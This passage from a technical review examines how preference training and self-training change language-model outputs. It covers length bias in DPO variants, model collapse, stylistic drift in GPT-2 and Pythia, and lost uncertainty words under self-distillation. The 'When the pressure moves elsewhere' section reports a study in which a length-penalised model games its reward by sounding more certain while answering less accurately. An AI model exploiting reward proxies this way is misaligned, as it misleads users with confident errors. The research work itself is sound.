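Ferrara and colleagues compared three of these methods on the same human judgements, using models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also tested how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted new human choices, comparing pairs of answers that differed greatly in length with pairs that didn't. Higher accuracy on the pairs that differed greatly indicates that the model has learned the length bias, while lower accuracy indicates that the correction went too far.

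| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

SamPO made answers at least as long as DPO did. This fits its design, since equalising the token counts removes only the loss's own dependence on length. If people usually choose the longer answer, the model can still learn that preference from equal numbers of tokens.

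R-DPO is sensitive to α. With the published value of 0.02, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. But in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' experiment, answers were still 1,613 characters long after four rounds with α = 0.01, only slightly shorter than the 1,709 characters without it. A developer therefore has to tune α for each dataset and model, and perhaps for each round.

### Correcting the pairs

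A developer can instead remove the bias before training, when choosing which answers win. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, rank a model's own answers by implicit reward minus a length penalty:

r(x, y) = β log [πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)] − α|y|

Here |y| is the length in characters. Without the penalty, winning answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. A random search found the α that brought this difference closest to zero. At α = 0.023, winners were on average 21 characters shorter. The search doesn't need a new training run for each α because it only re-ranks existing answers.

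Chen and colleagues also mixed in some of the original human preference data. With both changes, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.0 points for one starting model and 9.4 for another.

Individual pairs can have a length bias even when the average length difference is zero. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* reports that balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not stop answers from shrinking. Even when the two answers in every pair were within 30 characters of each other, the median length fell to 170 characters. The training rewarded a colloquial style, and colloquial answers tend to be short. Adding an SFT loss to DPO, to keep the model close to good answers, fixed the collapse in length.

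*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a successor to the self-rewarding method, uses length alongside the judge's score to choose the preferred answer. Removing the length criterion raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate. Discarding answers over 2,500 characters instead lowered both.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) corrects for length in the reward model, training it to rely less on length before it labels any pairs. The paper reports that DPO on these labels gave higher win rates and controlled length better than a length-controlled version of DPO.

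Length bias can also arise without a judge. Some developers take the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers used both these pairs and pairs judged by GPT. It found that both kinds favoured longer answers. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the preferred answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from two Qwen3 models, by a median of 510 characters across all pairs. With Olmo2 models, it was longer in only 55% of pairs.

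Preference-feature preservation, a method by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, is meant to stop one popular feature from crowding out the others over several rounds of training. Its objective does not include length. GPT-4o first infers which features, such as clarity, conciseness or vividness, led people to prefer each chosen answer in a human dataset. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts in the same overall proportions. These features are turned into system prompts, which the model is given when it writes its answers.

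After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,135 at the start. The length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, against 13.1% for ordinary iterative DPO. The varied system prompts probably limited length, and the proportions may have had little effect on it. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues assigned the features at random, answers were almost the same length, averaging 1,211 characters. But the win rate fell to 11.6%, so matching the features to the prompts did improve the answers.

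### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A length penalty can make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on its own answers, with this reward:

R'(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

R is the score from a reward model. With λ at 4 or 8, answers became shorter as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift. The result held across four random seeds, though only for one small model.

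Their explanation is that reward models favour several traits that tend to occur together. If training penalises length, the model can still raise its score through another trait, such as sounding certain. Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar with formatting. When R-DPO at its published strength collapsed the answers, 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted into another form. The usual tests score a fixed set of answers, but the shift appears only in what the trained model writes. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the model's new answers, along with correctness. By that standard, the evidence for the remedies above is incomplete, because a length-controlled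 win rate would not show a rise in confident errors.

### Is the extra length useful?

Some added length is surely useful, since a fuller answer can cover something a short one missed. Borisov and colleagues describe an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the extra information in them. Length and quality also rose together in one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They trained the fine-tuned Mistral-7B to make its two ways of judging agree, using only pairs on which the two already agreed. Over three rounds, answers grew from 953 to 1,941 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%.

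That method included a length penalty on the judge's scores, but the penalty had little effect. Without it, the last round ended at 2,083 characters and 23.4%. Most of the gain seems to have come from more reliable preferences, so growth in length is not by itself a sign of failure.

The length-controlled rate can't fully settle the matter, because the regression removes any advantage associated with longer answers, including any they gain by being more complete. Similarly, Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference votes alone cannot distinguish a trait that deserves a reward from one that every annotator overrates by the same amount, because both produce the same choices. A developer needs outside evidence, such as whether the longer answers are more often correct.

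*Legal Research Bench* (2026) provides such a check for legal questions. Current models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Experts' complete answers averaged 536 words. The models' extra text was largely unnecessary headings, background and legal points that nobody disputed.

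Padding is easier to identify when the right answer is very short. Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts with such answers and counted the characters each model used beyond a minimal sufficient answer. For example, "Canberra" has eight characters, so a model that uses 108 to name the capital of Australia has an excess of 100. The median excess varied by a factor of about ten across 76 models, so some current assistants avoid most of this padding. Neither benchmark shows which stage of training caused the extra length.

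### Training that did not lengthen answers

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) shows how much the training prompts matter. The researchers trained a base model by reinforcement learning on its own answers. The rewards came from either a program that checked final results or a reward model that scored whole answers. They measured answer length on AlpacaEval, where the model averaged 668 tokens before this training.

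| Training | Average length on AlpacaEval (tokens) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 668 |
| Checked final results | 434–440 |
| Reward model, mathematics prompts | 400 |
| Reward model, web prompts | 528 |
| Reward model, mathematics and chat prompts | 665 |
| Reward model, chat prompts | 729 |

Only the run trained purely on chat prompts ended with longer answers than the starting model. Training on mathematics prompts gave the shortest answers even though a reward model did the scoring, so using a reward model doesn't always make answers longer. A base model has had no instruction training and may ramble, which could explain part of the drop in length. Answer length on a mathematics test stayed close to the starting level in every run.

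The researchers also corrected win rates on Arena-Hard, another test with an automated judge, for length and formatting. The correction lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the models' ranking. Unlike the later rounds of self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct, these runs improved the answers by more than length and formatting could explain.

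## Eleven generations of unselected self-training: which features of language grow

Judges and rewards drove the growth in mentions of goblins and in answer length. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) used neither. Five models repeatedly wrote text and trained on all of it, and some features of their language still grew. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks almost disappeared. This was surprising because earlier work had led researchers to expect a general loss of variety.

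### Model collapse, the earlier expectation

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. The model first loses rare content, and later its output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. The paper attributes this to the chance loss of rare items, models that can't represent the data exactly, and training that doesn't fit it exactly.

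Their simplest case uses numbers instead of language. They fit a bell curve to some numbers, draw the same quantity of new numbers from it, fit another curve to those, and repeat. Each estimate of the variance is too high or too low by chance, and the errors don't cancel. For example, a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original. With enough rounds, the variance shrinks to zero.

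For their language experiments, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model, and Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. Perplexity on the original test text rose over the generations when they kept no original data, and rose only slightly when they kept a random 10%. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing at random, so sharpening probably contributed too.

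Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured sentence structure directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They represented each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations, converted the trees to vectors and averaged the distance between pairs. Over six rounds with a slightly larger OPT model, structural variety declined, most clearly in creative tasks such as story writing.

Some of the fastest collapses may be software accidents. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that the popular text generator vLLM gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws if the batch has one seed. Reusing that seed each round favors the same words again. In one small model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds, but it stayed above 99% when each prompt had its own seed.

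### What grew and what shrank

Liu used GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-2.8B. All five are small base models, not assistants.

In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from a set of 32 declarative sentence openings. It then trained on all of them for one pass, and the trained model wrote the next 3,000. No human text entered the loop. The original model's texts count as generation 0, so the eleven generations span ten rounds of training. Sampling used a temperature of 0.9, a top-p threshold of 0.95, only the 50 most likely tokens, and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared.

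Liu chose seventeen features in advance and counted them per token. The table shows GPT-2's rates for thirteen of them, as multiples of the rates in generation 0. The depth column is explained below.

| Feature | Depth | Generation 2 | Generation 6 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives ("however", "moreover") | 0 | 1.45 | 2.36 | 2.26 |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | 0 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
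| Em-dashes | 0 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Regular past tense ("walked") | 1 | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| Semicolons | 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Parentheses | 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Passives | 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Irregular past tense ("went") | 2 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Relative clauses | 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
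| Adverbial clauses | 2 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Subjunctives | 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

By generation 10, connectives had risen 126%, hedges 44% and em-dashes 29%, while question marks had fallen 92% and passives 56%. Most of the change came early. Passives had halved by generation 2, and connectives stopped growing after generation 6. The loop moved GPT-2 to a new, roughly stable style rather than amplifying these features indefinitely.

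### Does grammatical depth explain it?

Liu proposes that whether a feature becomes more or less common depends mainly on its structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it needs. "However" can go in almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. A passive needs rearranged arguments and a form of "be", so its depth is 2. If a model gets each relation right with probability p, a structure of depth d appears with a probability of roughly p to the power d. Deep structures therefore appear too rarely in the samples that the next model learns from.

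The last step is incomplete because training on exact samples doesn't, on average, make a feature more or less common. Depth could therefore explain why subjunctives are rare, but not why they become rarer. The proposed explanation for why connectives become more common, a rich-get-richer effect in which each generation over-represents them, has the same problem.

The statistical support is also uneven. Liu calculated each feature's rate of decline and correlated it with depth. In GPT-2 the correlation was 0.37 (p = 0.14), which could easily be chance. Three shorter runs with different random seeds gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18. The other four models gave correlations between 0.50 and 0.71, but only two of the five models' results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaging each feature over all five models gives a correlation of 0.66 (p = 0.004). A feature's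 original frequency was a much weaker predictor than depth.

So there probably is a pattern across models, but "deep syntax dies", as the paper's subtitle puts it, describes GPT-2 better than the larger ones:

| Average change by depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
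| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

In Pythia-2.8B, which has the strongest correlation, the deeper features hardly changed on average, so the pattern comes from the growth of surface features. The depth-2 figure for Pythia-1.4B is mostly due to parentheses, which rose 723% when the model drifted into forum-style text. The subjunctive is the only feature at depth 3.

Exclamation marks don't fit the pattern, since they have a depth of 0 but fell 99%. Liu calls this the exception that proves the rule, arguing that exclamation marks were too rare at the start for the rich-get-richer effect to take hold. But in a separate sample from the original GPT-2, they occurred 1.03 times per 1,000 tokens and hedges 1.16 times. It seems unlikely that a threshold between those two rates explains why exclamation marks nearly disappeared while hedges grew 44%. The declarative prompts are a simpler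 explanation, since they lead to essay-like text with little reason to exclaim or ask questions. Dropping exclamation and question marks from the analysis slightly strengthens the overall correlation, so the prompts don't explain the whole pattern.

### The human-text control and the sampler

As a control, Liu put GPT-2 through the same procedure with 3,000 new human-written texts in each generation. The correlation with depth fell to 0.04 and every feature's rate stayed nearly constant, so further training in general is not the cause.

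*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control and measured perplexity on real text. After Pythia-160M had trained on its own output for five generations, its perplexity was 2.13 times that of a copy trained on the same amount of real text. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 1.46.

But the control texts in Liu's experiment were both written by people and free of the sampler's lowered temperature, two kinds of truncation and repetition penalty. The sampler's sharpening alone could have had a sizeable effect. If the student fitted its data perfectly, ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 would turn a 60% preference into 76%.

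In a shorter run at temperature 1 without truncation, the surface features fell by about 11% on average over five generations, whereas in the main run they had risen 27% by generation 4. The shorter run's average includes exclamation marks, so connectives did better than it suggests. If exclamation marks fell by 90%, the other three surface features would have risen about 15% on average. With tighter truncation, almost every feature declined. The large growth in connectives seems to need particular sampling settings.

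The repetition penalty could explain several of the oddest results, though no experiment has isolated its effect. In Hugging Face's software, a penalty of 1.1 multiplies a repeated token's score by 1.1 if the score is negative. This lowers a score of −5 to −5.5, which cuts the token's weight by 39%, and a score of −40 to −44, which cuts it by 98%.

Such a penalty favours words that a text hasn't used yet. Most irregular past tenses come from a few very common verbs, such as "was", "had" and "said", which a text would normally repeat, while regular ones come from thousands of different verbs. The penalty would push irregular forms down and regular ones up, as happened in GPT-2, regardless of depth. Connectives and hedges also come from long lists of words that a text can use once each. Em-dashes don't fit this explanation, because they are the same token every time and still grew. Repeating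 the main run with only the penalty removed would test the idea.

### Higher complexity scores, less variety

GPT-2's writing appeared to get richer by standard measures. From generation 0 to generation 10, the average depth of its sentence trees rose from 3.82 to 5.55, the number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, and words got longer. The number of different words in a 100-word stretch rose from 89 to 98. Ordinary English repeats "the" and "of" far too often to reach 98, so that figure is more likely due to the repetition penalty than to a large vocabulary.

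The conflict with the falling features comes partly from the units. Liu counted clauses per sentence in one measure and features per token in the other. Clauses per sentence rose 33%, from 1.86 to 2.48. If sentences also grew from 20 words to 30, clauses per 100 words would have fallen 11%, from 9.3 to 8.3. A repetition penalty would encourage longer sentences, because it also applies to full stops.

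An average can also rise while variety falls. If half of a model's sentences have a tree depth of 2 and half have a depth of 8, the average is 5. If every sentence then has a depth of 6, the average has risen but the depths no longer vary. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, found a milder version of this without self-training. They gave assistant models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles and compared the continuations with the originals. The Llama model's sentences had deeper trees on average, but the depths varied less. On forum answers, the average rose but the range of depths did not clearly narrow.

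Liu argues that GPT-2's added complexity is only superficial, with phrases chained together instead of nested. The published example doesn't support this well. It begins "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps", and Liu describes it as having a single subordinate clause. The sentence is muddled, but it has at least four, introduced by "that", "while", "how quickly" and "so".

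Measures of word variety can miss a complete breakdown. In Liu and Han's runs with separate seeds, one model's text turned into word salad and then into strings of brackets, while nearly all of its four-word sequences remained distinct.

### Keeping human text in the mix

Most experiments that produced collapse replaced each generation's training data with new synthetic text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, which keeps the original data and adds each generation's output to it. They trained small models from scratch on short children's stories and measured the loss on original stories, where lower is better:

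| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation also means more training data. To check whether quantity alone explained the benefit, the researchers trained the small GPT-2 on an equally large set made only of new synthetic stories. The model's loss still rose, to 2.18. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of keeping human-written data in particular.

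A simple model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data, and the new data carry fresh random noise. With replacement, every round adds a full dose of error, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first fit. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data in round k. Its noise moves the fit by 1/k as much and adds 1/k² as much squared error:

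1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the new data is added to it. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow.

Training on all the accumulated text takes more compute each round, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a fixed budget, in which each model trains on a random sample from the pool. Losses rose more than when models trained on the whole pool, but they usually levelled off. Losses kept rising when each round's synthetic text replaced all earlier text. If every round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share of the sample falls to 9% after ten rounds.

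The same researchers found that a little synthetic data helped when real data were scarce, but any amount hurt when real data were plentiful. Their fine-tuning results for Gemma 2 need some caution because Liu and Han found that three quarters of the rows in one released dataset were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each, which is consistent with a shared random seed. The experiments with bell curves don't depend on the software behind that dataset, and they gave the same ranking of methods.

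How much human text is enough depends on how strongly the loop favours a habit. In GPT-2, connectives grew by about 21% per round over the first four rounds. Suppose that the sampler always raises their rate by 21%, that a fixed share of each training set is human text with the original rate, and that the student reproduces the mixture exactly. Connectives then reach these multiples of the original rate:

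| Human share of each training set | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | No limit |
| 10% | 3.9 | No limit |
| 20% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The real growth levelled off at about 2.3 even without human text, so the larger figures are too high. The useful part is the threshold, here a human share of about 17%, below which human text slows the growth without stopping it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) likewise warns that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

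*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper, shows that mixing in real data generally doesn't remove the damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Its apparent conflict with the case for accumulation comes from a difference in standards. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, while the stricter standard requires a mixed dataset to be as good as an equally large one made only of real data.

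The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which studied a single round of pretraining, found that rephrased text could bring substantial benefits when mixed with natural text. Synthetic textbooks often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

These studies mostly measure loss, so they don't show that human text would keep the frequency of connectives or hedges stable. Liu suggests adding fiction, legal prose and scientific writing to restore passives and embedded clauses, but did not test any mixture. The closest evidence on a verbal habit is the goblin experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in which ordinary answers collected before the habit existed prevented most of its spread.

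## Answers written with the solution in view: how expressed uncertainty is lost

Hedges such as "perhaps" can almost disappear when a model writes its training answers with the solution in its prompt, although they became more common in Liu's GPT-2 experiment. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 800 correct answers it had written this way to mathematics problems, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by more than half.

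### What a visible solution does to an answer

Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model, meaning it writes a long stretch of reasoning before its final answer. They chose 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and counted their ten uncertainty words, such as "wait".

| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
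|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model was given the full solution, its expressions of uncertainty fell by 95% per answer. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, because the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by about two thirds. Giving the model a solution of about 640 tokens with the reasoning removed raised accuracy a lot but barely changed how the model wrote.

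The model is right 98% of the time when its prompt includes the full solution, so its confident manner is justified. The same confidence is unjustified in the student, which is given only the problem and is right 30% of the time.

The student also can't learn to be confident only when it is right. Suppose that at some point in a problem either method A or method B might work, and the student can't tell which. It continues with A 45% of the time, B 45% and "Wait" 10%. In half of these cases the teacher's solution uses A, so the teacher gives A 98% and the other two options 1% each. In the other half it gives B 98%. The best fit to both is their average, which is 49.5% for each method and 1% for "Wait". After training, the student is no better at picking the right method, but it stops to check only a tenth as often.

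*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the ideal student matches this average when the teacher's distribution comes first in the KL divergence. The paper therefore predicts that training can make the student's next token less predictable where the solution matters most. In Kim and colleagues' on-policy experiments with the same model, the next token instead became more predictable overall. Average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, so the loss of uncertainty words was more than a change of wording. In Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, entropy stayed at about 0.1.

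### Training on two sets of correct answers

To find out whether the confident manner does harm, Kim and colleagues built two training sets of 800 correct answers each. The model wrote one set with no help and the other with the full solution in view. They then ran SFT on each set and tested the resulting models on four collections of problems, including AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition.

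| Accuracy | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| After unguided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| After solution-guided answers | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on unguided answers changed the model little, as the zero-gradient result would suggest, although keeping only correct answers is a mild form of selection. Training on solution-guided answers lowered accuracy on every test, including the easier ones. A filter that checks final answers would have passed both sets, so a correct final answer isn't enough to make a self-generated response safe to train on.

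The two sets also differed in length, at about 12,000 tokens per answer against 2,000. The experiment shows that solution-guided targets did harm, but because of this difference it can't show how much of the harm came from losing the uncertainty words and how much from losing the reasoning around them.

### When the student writes its own answers

On-policy training doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues tested Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), an on-policy self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues, and compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those with the right result.

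With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO cut the DeepSeek model's AIME24 accuracy by about 40% of its starting value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The relative loss was 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, both with thinking switched on. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 count all expressions of doubt, including those not on their list. The average per response was 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

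The teacher's and student's predictions differed unusually sharply on words that express uncertainty. At "Hmm", the KL divergence between them was up to 6.8 times the average over frequent tokens. The training signal is therefore especially strong where the student starts to reconsider.

In one AIME24 problem, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9. It then multiplied ten options for each of three columns and answered 1,000. It missed the constraint that the digits in the top row must also add up to 8, which leaves only 45 ways. The GRPO-trained model kept checking its work and found this constraint.

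In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five thinking models they trained with full solutions. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8% and the smallest from 61.2% to 60.4%. They also trained the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger model as its teacher. This raised accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher didn't have the solution, but lowered it to 35.0% when it did. All the training answers were cut off at 4,096 tokens, with or without the solution, so practising on short answers can't be the whole cause.

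The damage depended on how many tokens the models could write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer before running out. With 32,000 tokens or more, the originals usually did better. A developer who tested only with a short limit could mistake the damage for an improvement in efficiency.

### Do the words themselves matter?

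Kim and colleagues directly tested the effect of suppressing their ten uncertainty words by adding a penalty to GRPO. GRPO normally raises the probability of the tokens in a better-than-average answer, but the penalty lowered the probability of these words even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that suppressing the words does harm. But "wait" usually introduces a check, so a model that stops writing the word probably also stops checking.

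Other experiments show that word counts are a poor measure of the damage. In Kaur and colleagues' five models, words that signal verification fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while words for backtracking and hedging fell by less than 5%. Each answer contained fewer of these words mostly because the answers were shorter. In *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's hesitation words went from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 52.5%. The share of its answers that cited a solution it could not see rose from 14% to 67%, an extreme form of the "Based on the text" habit.

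Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tried to protect words like "wait" by excluding from the loss the positions where the student had written one. The student used them about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve. One possible reason is that the loss covers the whole vocabulary, so the teacher's low probability for "wait" still affects the loss wherever the student writes some other word.

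They also found that the teacher lowered the probability of words that express uncertainty whether the student thought at length or answered directly. Yet in both model families they tested, training on direct answers brought early gains and training on long thinking brought losses. The lower probability of these words therefore can't by itself predict whether training will help. The most likely explanation is that training damages the search for a solution, and that uncertainty words are an unreliable sign of that search. Kaur and colleagues likewise say that their evidence doesn't establish the cause.

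### Where shorter, surer answers did better

In chemistry, SDPO produced much shorter answers than GRPO, and accuracy rose faster. In the medical experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, answers were also somewhat shorter and more accurate, so a confident manner isn't always a fault.

Kim and colleagues think the difference lies in how much the training problems vary. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. A model trained on hundreds of equation-balancing problems may have little need to consider other approaches. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and the competition problems used for testing differ from those in the training set.

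They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen competition problems, the models trained with SDPO on the fewest problems lost the most accuracy.

The experiment supports their explanation, but a high score on a handful of repeated problems may be partly due to memorisation. Chemistry also differs from mathematics in other ways, such as how much search a typical question needs. Whatever the explanation, the loss can go undetected if the test questions are like the training questions.

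### Fewer kinds of solution

A teacher can also narrow the range of methods a student uses. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied training in which the teacher's prompt contains one of the student's own correct answers. They compared this method with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, measuring how often a single answer was right and how often at least one of 16 answers was.

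| Model and training | One answer right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models were better on average but gained less from extra attempts, because their answers to the same question were similar. Part of this difference in gains may come from guessing, since a model that guesses differently each time will eventually pick the right letter.

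The theory behind the result is easiest to follow with a fixed teacher and no extra penalty for leaving the original model. If π₀ is the original model and c is the correct answer shown to the teacher, the ideal student is:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( E[ log π₀(y | x, c) − log π₀(y | x) ] )

The expectation is over the answers c that the teacher might see. An answer becomes more likely if the teacher tends to give it a higher probability after seeing other correct answers. But under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal model multiplies each correct answer's probability by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

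Suppose 75% of a model's correct answers use method A and 25% use method B. Seeing an answer that uses A adds 1 to the log-odds of A over B, and seeing one that uses B subtracts 1. The average shift is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which multiplies the odds of A by about 1.65 and raises A's share to 83%. If the new model then supplies the demonstrations, the next round raises A's share to 91%, so method B is disappearing even though it is just as correct.

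According to this formula, an even mix of demonstrations would stop the drift. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested varied demonstrations on a puzzle in which a model must find one of several valid paths through a network. They took the demonstrations from other trained models and gradually increased their variety, but the student models' solutions still varied little, so the formula isn't the whole explanation. Their loss also used the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence, which may have contributed.

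Measuring entropy did not reveal the problem on the science questions, where the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same method, so developers need to sample several answers to each question and compare their methods or count the problems solved.

### Giving the teacher less

The simplest remedy is to give the teacher less information. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution, SDPO did less damage to both thinking models, though both models still ended below their starting accuracy on AIME24. Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer, which kept students closer to their original accuracy and response length than the full solution did.

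In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) nevertheless rank the bare final answer as the riskiest kind of help, because the student can't work it out from what it sees. Their evidence of harm comes from a strong model teaching a weaker one. They describe the final answer as inert when a model teaches itself, which fits Kaur and colleagues' result better than the ranking does.

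A teacher may not need the solution. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) let the teacher think while the student answered directly. Students scored higher when their teachers saw only the problem than when their teachers also saw the solution. The difference was 15.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the students could think during the test, the differences were small and mixed.

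Their tests of the teacher help to explain this. When shown the solution, the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 64% of problems it had previously failed 12 times, compared with 1% without the solution. But teachers of three sizes flagged only 13% to 26% of partial answers containing a mistake, even with the solution, and the two larger teachers did worse with it than without it. A model can use a solution to get the right result without being able to tell where someone else's attempt went wrong.

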